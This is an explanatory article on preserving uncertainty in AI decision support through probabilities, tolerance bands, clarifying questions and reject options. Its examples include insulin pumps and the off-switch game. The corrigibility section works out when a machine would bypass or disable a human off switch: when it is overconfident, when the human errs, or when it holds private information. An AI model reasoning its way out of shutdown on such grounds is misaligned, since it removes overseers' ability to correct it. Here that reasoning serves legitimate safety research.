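# Tolerance bands and uncertainty in AI decision support: probabilities, options and clarifying questions in place of directives

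## How a system turns uncertainty into a directive, and the alternatives

AI decision support is software that estimates something uncertain, such as which disease is causing a set of symptoms or what a user meant by a typed request, and uses the estimate to advise a person or act on their behalf. An estimate can be more or less certain, but the output often doesn't show this. For example, a screening program marks a scan positive, and a chatbot writes one answer. A directive is an output that names one action and leaves out how likely it is to be right.

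Instead of giving a directive, a system can hold off while a quantity stays inside an acceptable range, state a probability, return several options, ask a question, or hand the case to a person. Work on these alternatives is scattered across statistics, control engineering and research on language models (the programs behind chatbots), and it has no common name. "Tolerance band" and "uncertainty-preserving control" describe parts of the subject, but they are not standard terms in AI research.

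Tolerance bands come from engineering, where a controller should not react to every small deviation. In *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026), a software agent in a mobile network has a target r for a measured quantity y, such as data throughput, and a tolerance δ, and it stays inactive while |y − r| ≤ δ. In decision support, a tolerance band is a range of values or probabilities within which a system does not commit to a correction or an action. "Uncertainty-preserving control" is only a descriptive phrase. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put "uncertainty preserving" in quotation marks and apply it to training methods that researchers have yet to develop.

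### One request, four stages

Suppose an office worker types "move Thursday's review to next week" into an assistant program. The calendar shows two reviews on Thursday, a budget review and a design review. The program uses the calendar and the worker's earlier requests to estimate a 60% chance that the worker means the budget review and a 40% chance that the worker means the design review.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, sets out the decision theory for cases like this. It involves a state that the system cannot observe (which review the worker means), an observation (the words and the calendar), a set of possible actions, and a utility, which scores how good each action is in each state. Simeone shows that a system aiming for the best average result needs only the probability of each state from the observation. A system that passes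 on less than those probabilities may therefore lose information that the best choice depends on.

The program goes through four stages between the request and the reply. In the estimate, it weighs the possible readings against the evidence. The belief is the set of probabilities it carries forward, here 60% and 40%. The decision combines those probabilities with the consequences of being right or wrong. The message is what the worker reads. The 40% can disappear at any stage after the estimate.

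Uncertainty disappears earliest if the program keeps only the most likely interpretation. Every later step then treats an interpretation that was 60% likely the same as one that was 99% likely. Language models often behave as if this had happened. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous questions without hinting at the ambiguity, and let a simulated user correct wrong guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to answer in the first turn, and on a set of general-knowledge questions they made 0.88 and 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation, respectively.

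The second reading may still be available inside the model, though. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models labelled the ambiguous ones correctly, often 60–80% of the time. When the prompt only asked for an answer, typically more than 95% of responses gave one, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Many of the same models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, which makes the first result weaker than it looks, but the gap between judging and answering is still very wide.

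A cut-off loses the information at the decision stage. Suppose the program keeps its 60/40 estimate but has a rule to act on any reading above 50%, so it moves the budget review. Whether that was sensible depends on how long a mistake would take to fix and how long a question would take to answer, and the rule includes neither. If a wrong move means twenty minutes of apologies, acting at 60% wastes eight minutes on average, far more than a fifteen-second question would take. If the worker can undo the move in ten seconds, acting at the same 60% wastes four seconds on average, and the question would take longer than that.

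*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes the usual 0.5 cut-off as a convention without a clear principle, and cites a cancer guideline that recommends surveillance below a predicted probability of 0.017 and preventive treatment above it. Harrell (2017), in *Classification vs. Prediction*, objects to building any cut-off into a predictive model. Harrell argues that users differ in how much errors harm them, so a program that outputs "yes" or "no" makes their choice for them, and does so too early.

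A model's decisions can also conflict with its own beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first asked small language models for a probability, then held the evidence fixed and changed only the penalties for each kind of error. In one case, the penalty was 100 for giving a struggling student unnecessary support and 1,000 for missing a dropout, so support was worthwhile even at a risk of about 9%. The models often chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given, and some of the probabilities shifted once penalties appeared in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues describe the largest models as fairly coherent by comparison. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that on hard questions language models kept answering when their stated confidence and the penalty for error favoured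 abstaining.

The last step where uncertainty is lost is the wording of the message. The program may estimate the probabilities correctly, and moving the budget review may be a reasonable risk, but the program then writes "Done, your review is now next Thursday." The worker sees that same sentence whether the chance that it moved the right review was 60% or 99%. "I moved the budget review; the design review is still this Thursday" is hardly longer, and it lets the worker notice if the program moved the wrong one.

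Yona and colleagues want a model's linguistic uncertainty, the doubt its words express, to match its intrinsic uncertainty, which is how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Adding "probably" is not enough to make them match. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the average intrinsic confidence behind each hedging phrase in 13 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of GPT-5's confidence based on these averages were off by 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were off by 0.08 and 0.12. So the same word from the same model can stand for different amounts of doubt, depending on the task.

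### Kinds of uncertainty

A figure of "60%" alone doesn't show whether more data or a question to the user could raise it. That depends on where the uncertainty comes from, and four sources matter here.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains even when there is nothing left to learn. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no extra context or training would let a model predict heads with more than 50% confidence.

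Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little written material. More text in that language would reduce the model's uncertainty.

An ambiguous request has more than one reasonable reading, as with the two reviews. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. The paper cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, are ambiguous in a similar way. More training would not remove this uncertainty, because only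 the user knows which reading they meant.

Finally, a situation may have several legitimate readings even after everyone has said what they mean. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, call this hermeneutic uncertainty and argue that some of it cannot be expressed in numbers. In their main example, a patient comes back often with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse, and the doctor must judge what to ask and what to write down. Elliott (2025), in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, discusses a similar case in law, in which a US judge asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The answer did not affect the outcome. Elliott argues that legal systems keep some words vague on purpose so that their meaning can follow changing norms, and that a confident single reading works against this.

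The boundaries between these kinds of uncertainty are less clear than the definitions suggest. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection* classifies ambiguous language as aleatoric uncertainty, which no further information can reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues treat ambiguity separately, because a chatbot can reduce it by asking a clarifying question. They also show that the older two-way split has problems even when no user is involved. Suppose a model has narrowed things down to two possibilities: an event is certain, or it is impossible. Its uncertainty from missing knowledge is at its maximum if that means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many remain. In experiments they cite, measures of the two kinds rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

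For someone building an assistant, it is probably most useful to distinguish doubts by what would resolve them. Asking the worker settles which review to move, but it doesn't help predict a coin toss. The right wording also depends on the source of the doubt. "It depends on what you meant" suits an ambiguous request, while "I do not recall" suits a gap in the model's knowledge, and Yona and colleagues point out that a model cannot choose between them from a single confidence score.

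### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Whatever their source, probabilities help only if they are reliable. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In the standard example, given in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain. Likewise, if the office assistant is calibrated, the likelier reading is right for 60% of the requests it judges to be 60/40. A program that turns each of these requests into a directive will therefore get 40 in every 100 wrong, and its output will not show which requests were doubtful.

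The table below shows three invented forecasters over the same 100 days, 30 of them wet.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days with that forecast | Wet days among them | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Informative | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Informative | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Overconfident | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Overconfident | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

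The overconfident forecaster fails the test because it rains on only 60% of the days given a 90% chance. The other two pass, but the first of them ignores the weather and always gives the base rate, the long-run share of wet days. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 40% would never take one with this forecaster, and would get wet on 30 days. With the informative forecaster, the same person would carry an umbrella on 40 days and get wet on six.

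Statisticians have known for decades that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells an example from DeGroot and Fienberg, in which one of two calibrated weathermen always gives a 50% chance of rain. His forecasts lack refinement, or sharpness, which is how much forecasts distinguish one day from another. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) adds that staying calibrated is harder when forecasts are more informative. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on some earlier measures of calibration error, a forecaster who always reports the base rate can score better than one who reports honest, varied probabilities.

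The same problem affects language models. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

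Calibration is still worth having. Simeone shows that if a system has only a predictor's calibrated probabilities to go on, treating them as true is the best policy on average.

### The alternatives to a directive

With its belief at 60/40, the office assistant could do any of the following instead of silently moving the budget review:

- Keep to a range. The program changes nothing until one reading passes, say, 80%. At 60% both reviews stay where they are. A band tells the program when to hold back but not what to do next, so it usually needs one of the other outputs beside it.
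- Report a probability. The worker sees "60% budget, 40% design" and chooses. Harrell defends this with rain forecasts: carrying an umbrella has a small cost, and the person carrying it should make the trade-off. Kirchhof and colleagues think numbers work best when another program receives them, and that people are better served by text explaining the possibilities.
- Return a list of options. The formal version is a prediction set, a list of candidates built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. At a rate of 90%, the assistant's list must include both reviews, because the budget review alone would be right only 60% of the time.
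- Ask a clarifying question. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* has an assistant that is unsure whom to call ask "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?", on the grounds that asking can cost less than calling the wrong person.
- Defer to a person. The program passes the request to, for example, a human secretary. Simeone counts this as one more action with its own utility, which may be negative.

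Choosing between a directive and its alternatives means trading off how much calibrated uncertainty reaches the person, how long the person waits, and how far the person trusts the system. A directive is quick and tends to win trust, but that trust is not always warranted. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that when people read language models' ordinary explanations, their estimates of the chance of a right answer were much less accurate than the models' own confidence scores. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by believing the models too much. Constant hedging, however, may look like incompetence. Yona and colleagues answer this objection by saying that a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code and state the rest plainly. That seems reasonable, but they offer it as an argument, not a tested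 result.

Clarifying questions delay the answer, and Dutta and colleagues measured this delay in conversation turns. When they told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions on general-knowledge questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.90 turns to 4.20. Many of the added questions were repetitive or irrelevant. On requests for charts, the same instruction lengthened conversations only from 1.83 turns to 2.30. A more careful prompt, written after reviewing where earlier conversations had gone wrong, reduced wrong assumptions on the general-knowledge questions only to 0.68 per conversation, but it kept conversations to 2.10 turns. It also raised the share of conversations with no wrong assumption and no wasted question from 32% to 39%.

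## Controlling to a range and acting under an uncertain goal

The most familiar device that keeps to a range is a household thermostat, whose tolerance band is a literal one, measured in degrees.

### Deadbands and hysteresis

Suppose a thermostat with a single set point of 20 °C turns the boiler on when its sensor reads below 20 and off at 20 or above. The room is at 20 °C, but the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 degrees either way, so over four minutes it reads 19.9, 20.1, 19.8 and 20.2. The boiler goes on, off, on and off while the room's temperature hardly changes. Engineers call this "hunting", and it wears out the boiler without making anyone more comfortable. Even a perfect sensor would not prevent it, because each burst of heating lifts the room just above 20 and each pause lets it fall just below.

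The usual remedy is to have two thresholds. Say the boiler turns on below 19.5 and off above 20.5. It comes on at 19.4 and stays on as the room warms through 19.6, 20.0 and 20.4. It goes off at 20.6 and stays off until the room cools below 19.5 again. None of the four noisy readings above would have made it switch.

The gap between the thresholds is a deadband, a range of readings that trigger no change. The thermostat also has hysteresis, meaning its output depends on its history. At 20.0, the boiler may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. A deadband can exist without hysteresis. For example, some motor controllers output nothing whenever the error is small, regardless of past readings.

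The drawback of the band is that the temperature varies by about a degree. The band has to be wider than the sensor's noise, which spans 0.4 degrees here, and narrower than the swing that people in the room would mind. The band involves no probabilities. Someone chose its width in advance for a certain amount of noise, and it does not widen if the sensor deteriorates.

### A target range for blood glucose

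Automated insulin delivery uses the same idea, and its mistakes can do serious harm. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin causes low glucose, which is a more urgent danger than high glucose, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

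Zone model predictive control, or zone-MPC, is one way to calculate the dose. Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, describe a standard version in detail. Every five minutes the program takes a new reading and uses a simple model of the body to predict glucose over the next 45 minutes. It looks for the series of doses over the next 25 minutes that gives the lowest total cost, delivers only the first dose, and starts again at the next reading. The cost has this form:

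J = Σ [max(0, L − G)² + Q · max(0, G − H)²] + Σ D · max(0, v)² + Σ [6500 · max(0, u)² + 100 · max(0, −u)²]

G is predicted glucose, and L and H are the lower and upper ends of the target zone, which is 90 to 120 mg/dL by day and 100 to 120 by night. Inside the zone, both parts of the first sum are zero, so by day predictions of 91 and 119 are equally good. Outside it, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the zone. By day, a prediction of 130 adds a penalty of 100Q and a prediction of 140 adds 400Q. The weight Q is larger when glucose stays high without rising steeply.

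In the second sum, v is the speed at which glucose is rising. This penalty helps the controller respond to meals, and it can apply even inside the zone, so the controller may react there when a thermostat would not. D makes the penalty heavier when glucose is between 140 and 180. In the last sum, u is the difference between the planned dose and the basal rate, the background supply of insulin already programmed into the user's pump. Adding insulin is penalized 65 times as heavily as withholding the same amount, which makes the controller much more cautious about adding it, where an error is more dangerous.

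Dassau, Harvey and colleagues, in *Design and Control of the Artificial Pancreas*, chose a target zone for glucose because aiming at a set point can make the controller act unnecessarily. A 2026 review, *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, describes zone-MPC as a way to keep glucose in a range with less pump activity and power use.

Control-IQ, software that runs on a commercial insulin pump, also has a target range, and the *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* calls its algorithm "treat to range". The table below combines patient guidance from Cambridge University Hospitals with the ADCES (2026) comparison of marketed systems. ADCES is a US association of diabetes educators.

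| Glucose predicted 30 minutes ahead | Response of the pump |
|---|---|
| Above 180 mg/dL | Gives extra basal insulin and a correction dose, at most once an hour |
| 160–180 mg/dL | Gives extra basal insulin |
| 112.5–160 mg/dL | Keeps to the user's programmed rate |
| 70–112.5 mg/dL | Reduces basal insulin |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Stops basal insulin |

The main trial of Control-IQ, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), assigned 112 patients to the system and 56 to a pump with a glucose sensor but no closed-loop control. It measured the share of time that glucose spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL, a wider range than the one the controller aims for. This share rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. Time below 70 mg/dL fell by 0.88 percentage points relative to the control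 group. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials and found a gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range, but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day.

Zone-MPC itself did not significantly improve time in range, the main measure, in *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues, 2022). In the trial, 35 adults spent 13 weeks on zone-MPC and 13 weeks on a sensor-augmented pump. Time in range was 69% with zone-MPC and 66% with the pump, but median time below 70 mg/dL was lower with zone-MPC, at 1.6% compared with 3.0%. The participants already had well-controlled diabetes, which left little room for improvement. A separate program also adjusted their insulin settings every week, and Pinsker and colleagues think it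 put too much weight on avoiding lows.

These trials all compared automation with much less automation, not a range with a set point. ADCES also lists rival automated pumps that aim at single targets such as 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. The trials are therefore good evidence that a controller with a tolerance band can work safely in people's homes, but they provide almost no evidence that it works because of the band.

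*Randomized, Crossover Trial of Control-IQ Technology with a Lower Treatment Range* (Brown, Laffel and colleagues, 2025) tested the position of the band more directly. It compared the usual range of 112.5–160 mg/dL with one of 90–130 mg/dL in 72 people aged 3 to 57. The lower range raised median time between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 65.8% to 68.0%, but also raised median time below 70 mg/dL from 1.6% to 2.0%. A clinician or patient has to decide whether less time with high glucose justifies slightly more time with low glucose.

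Pinsker and colleagues explain that when zone-MPC predicts glucose within the zone, the pump delivers the user's programmed basal rate. Doing nothing therefore means continuing with a default, and the controller keeps returning to that default even if it was set badly. They added the weekly adjustments for this reason.

### Acting on the best estimate or acting to learn

Zone-MPC tolerates a range of outcomes, but the version that Ozaslan and colleagues describe starts each plan from a single estimate of the person's current state and treats that estimate as exact. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026) departs from this by adding risk-sensitive planning to a similar objective function, which penalises glucose below 70 and above 180 mg/dL and gives more weight to the lows.

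Certainty equivalence can go badly wrong when the effect of a controller's actions is uncertain. One example is a shower with an unmarked lever. The water is 10 degrees too cold, and pushing the lever to the left is equally likely to make it hotter or colder. The two possible effects average to zero, so a controller that uses only the average treats the lever as having no effect and leaves it alone. The water stays cold, and the controller never gets evidence about which way to push. A controller that plans to learn pushes the lever a little. The water is briefly 9 or 11 degrees too cold, but the change shows which way to push.

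The Soviet engineer Feldbaum named this second approach dual control in 1960–61, because an action both moves the system towards its target and reveals how the system works. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes certainty-equivalent controllers as learning passively, updating their estimates from whatever their ordinary actions happen to reveal. Dual control also takes into account the observations that an action will produce later.

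According to a classical theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when the controller's actions don't affect how uncertain its estimates are, since experimenting then yields no extra information. The theorem applies to linear systems, where effects are proportional to actions, with costs that grow as the square of the error. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts that Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample to one half of the theorem, showing that certainty equivalence can be optimal even when actions do affect the uncertainty.

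Certainty-equivalent control can be nearly optimal once the remaining uncertainty is small. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a proof of this for linear systems, provided the controller is already good enough to keep the system stable. When it isn't, the paper proposes experiments that target the unknown quantities that matter most for control. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a policy that adds random variation to its actions while data are scarce and automatically switches to ordinary certainty-equivalent control when it has enough.

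It follows fairly clearly that a single best estimate is good enough when little uncertainty remains or when the controller can do nothing to reduce it. The office assistant with its 60/40 estimate is in neither position, because it can ask the worker and leave the calendar untouched in the meantime. An insulin pump is a harder case, because varying the doses would reveal how sensitive its user is to insulin, but each change would put the user at risk.

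### When the goal itself is uncertain

Thermostats and insulin pumps have explicit targets. An assistant often has to work out what its user wants, so it also has to choose between acting on its estimate of the goal and learning more.

Assistance games are a mathematical model of this situation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the standard version as a game in which a human and a machine share a utility function that only the human knows. The machine has to learn it from the human's behaviour. Fern and co-authors developed a version in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and co-authors independently developed another in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

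In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, conference version 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used such a game to ask when a machine has a reason to let a person turn it off. The machine moves first and has three options. It can carry out an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

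Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Only the human knows which value is correct.

- Acting straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Waiting beats the next best option by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human is rational, this advantage is never negative and is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The machine serves the human's interests, and a press of the switch is evidence about what those interests are, so the machine doesn't need a separate rule against disabling the switch.

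The link to certainty equivalence is close. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine that cannot learn more about its goal can replace the possible goals with their average and perform just as well. In the example the average is +2, so such a machine would act. The off switch changes the answer because the human's decision gives the machine new information before it acts.

The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. The table below keeps the payoffs at +10 and −10 and varies only the machine's probability that the action is good. The last column gives the human error rate at which waiting stops being better than acting.

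| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting | Human error rate that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

To derive the last column, suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e. In the 60% case, the human allows a good action with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and a bad one with probability 0.4 × e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 40%. The machine would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted without waiting. With equal gains and losses, waiting is therefore better only if the human makes fewer mistakes than the machine would. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing from waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

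The same arithmetic produces a tolerance band over probabilities. If the human errs 10% of the time, the AI's best policy is to switch off when the action has less than a 10% chance of being good, act when it has more than a 90% chance, and let the human decide in between. The band narrows as the human's error rate rises and disappears at 50%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate unreliable oversight with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so an off switch the toddler could press would make the trip less safe. For adults, they use a model in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. If β is 10, the human errs 48% of the time when the action is worth ±1, 27% when it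 is worth ±10, and 5% when it is worth ±30. In the 60/40 example, waiting would still be worth about 3.3 with this human, compared with 2 for acting.

They also derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and E[π′(U)] is its average over the machine's belief. C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if the human overruled it at random, regardless of the action's value. So waiting is worthwhile when the machine is very uncertain and the human's decisions closely track the action's real value.

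In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that a machine is hard to correct when it is overconfident and ineffective when it is underconfident. Unlike in a weather forecast, calibration here affects whether the machine accepts correction at all.

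### Objections to the off-switch result

Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction, and several have argued that the off-switch game makes corrigibility look easier than it is. One problem is that the machine acts on its own probabilities, which may be wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises an argument by Carey that a machine with mistaken beliefs about human values or human rationality can resist correction even within this framework. The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 60%, but the machine puts it at 99%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The machine calculates a value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts, although the true values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for waiting.

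Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that designers must represent uncertainty accurately, but they do not say how, and they left mistaken models to future work. *The Veto Variable* also sets out Christiano's reply that corrigibility could plausibly be a stable result of training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. Deference would then not have to depend on a correct calculation about human preferences. This is an argument about what training might do, and the off-switch theorem does not support it.

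Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human in their game is the only source of information about the goal. A machine that could learn the goal elsewhere might disable the switch, find out and then decide. In the 60/40 case, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, while learning the truth independently and without penalty would be worth 6. A similar problem arises when the human knows less than the machine. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and co-authors showing that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown, and adds that this matters most where machines are more capable than the people overseeing them.

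These objections don't challenge the basic assumption that the machine is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls satisfying that assumption a difficult open problem in its own right, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts updates. *The Oversight Game* describes another alternative, by Nayebi, which ranks objectives in strict order of priority and provably meets a set of corrigibility criteria without uncertainty about preferences. So uncertainty about the goal can lead to corrigibility, but it may not be necessary.

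Within the off-switch game, however, uncertainty seems essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who first communicates a preference to the machine, which uses it to estimate what the human wants. If the human is fully rational, the machine never disables the switch. If the human makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the machine to leave the switch alone. The paper proposes extending the model to repeated exchanges, because a real assistant and its user interact many times.

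In an assistance game, a person's choice is evidence of what they prefer. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a mandate is more than an inferred preference. In the office example, the assistant might be 99% sure that the worker would like a meeting cancelled and still not have permission to cancel it, and being more certain would not change that.

For years it was also unclear whether anyone could solve assistance games of a realistic size, since the machine has to consider every goal the human might have. *The Oversight Game* credits AssistanceZero, a 2025 system, with the first scalable method. AssistanceZero helped users in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Other researchers have since applied assistance games to language-model assistants that ask questions.

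## Thresholds for acting, asking and handing over

In the off-switch game, the machine did best by consulting the human when the probability that the human wanted the action was in a middle range, and the human's error rate set the limits of that range. Asking also takes up the user's time. An assistant that weighs that time against the benefit of asking should do nothing when the user probably doesn't want the action, act when the user almost certainly does, and ask in between.

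Versions of this rule come from three fields. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out when a doctor should test a patient before deciding on treatment. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies the idea to office software.

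### Deriving the two thresholds

Horvitz's program, LookOut, worked alongside Microsoft's email program Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut used the message's wording to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something or see the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

Suppose a similar assistant finds an email that seems to propose a meeting. It can book the meeting and invite everyone involved. The payoffs below are invented, in minutes of the user's time:

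- Booking a meeting that the user wants is worth +10.
- Booking a meeting that the user doesn't want is worth −30, because the user has to cancel it and apologise.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking costs 2, and the answer settles the matter.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the meeting. If the assistant cannot ask, acting is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30, which is above zero only when p is above 0.75. This single cut-off is higher than 0.5 because an unwanted booking loses three times as much as a wanted one gains.

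If the assistant can ask, doing so subtracts 2 from the expected value whatever the answer, and it books the meeting only after a yes, so asking is worth 10p − 2. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.20. Acting without asking is worth 40p − 30, which exceeds 10p − 2 when p is above 28/30, or about 0.93.

| Probability that the user wants the meeting | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
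|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −26 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 0 | 3 | −10 | Ask |
| 75% | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 7 | 6 | Ask |
| 97% | 0 | 7.7 | 8.8 | Act |

An assistant that is 90% likely to be right would book the meeting if it had only the single cut-off, but it should check first if it can also ask.

If asking a question reduces the value of the outcome by c, the assistant should ask when p is between c/10 and 1 − c/30. Asking is worthwhile from 5% to 98% when c is 0.5, but only from 50% to 83% when c is 5. At c = 7.5, the band shrinks to a single point, 0.75, because 7.5 is the highest value of information in this example, meaning the most the assistant can expect to gain by learning the answer before it acts. At p = 0.75, acting and doing nothing both have an expected value of 0, while an assistant that knew the answer would gain 10 three times out of four.

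The thresholds depend on the situation because the payoffs do. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If that harm were 60 instead of 30, the assistant would need to be 97% sure before acting without asking. Horvitz also notes that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If the harm from doing nothing about a wanted meeting were 10, asking would be worthwhile at a probability of 10% or more, instead of 20%.

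LookOut could also do part of what it was asked to do and leave the rest to the user. When it could not identify a specific time in the message, it showed the relevant day, week or month in the calendar. Horvitz argued that a modest step in the right direction can save the user from having to undo a more ambitious action that turned out to be wrong.

### The reject option

Chow's work began with machines that read printed characters. When worn type or electrical noise made a character hard to recognise, the machine could guess or reject it. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) chose the rule that minimises expected loss, given weights for the consequences of each decision.

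In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0, and a rejection costs c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for this case:

Reject when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − c.

Suppose c is 0.1 and the machine assigns an 85% probability to a smudged character being a 7. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.15, which is more than c, so the machine should reject. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so guessing is always better than rejecting if c is above 0.5.

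One error is often worse than another, as in the calendar example. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to reject if the smallest expected loss among the possible answers is larger than the loss from rejecting. For the calendar assistant, doing nothing loses an expected 10p in missed benefit, and booking loses 30(1 − p) in unwanted meetings. Both exceed the loss of 2 from rejecting exactly when p is between 0.20 and 0.93. Chow's rejection and Horvitz's question therefore have the same thresholds, provided that whoever receives the rejected case always gets it right.

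Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. For example, suppose a machine that accepted characters with up to a 10% chance of error starts accepting those with up to 11%. If this lets through 200 more characters, about 21 of them will be wrong. Adding up such steps from a threshold of zero gives the total number of errors without anyone checking the answers. The calculation relies on the machine's probabilities being correct.

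### Tests that can be wrong

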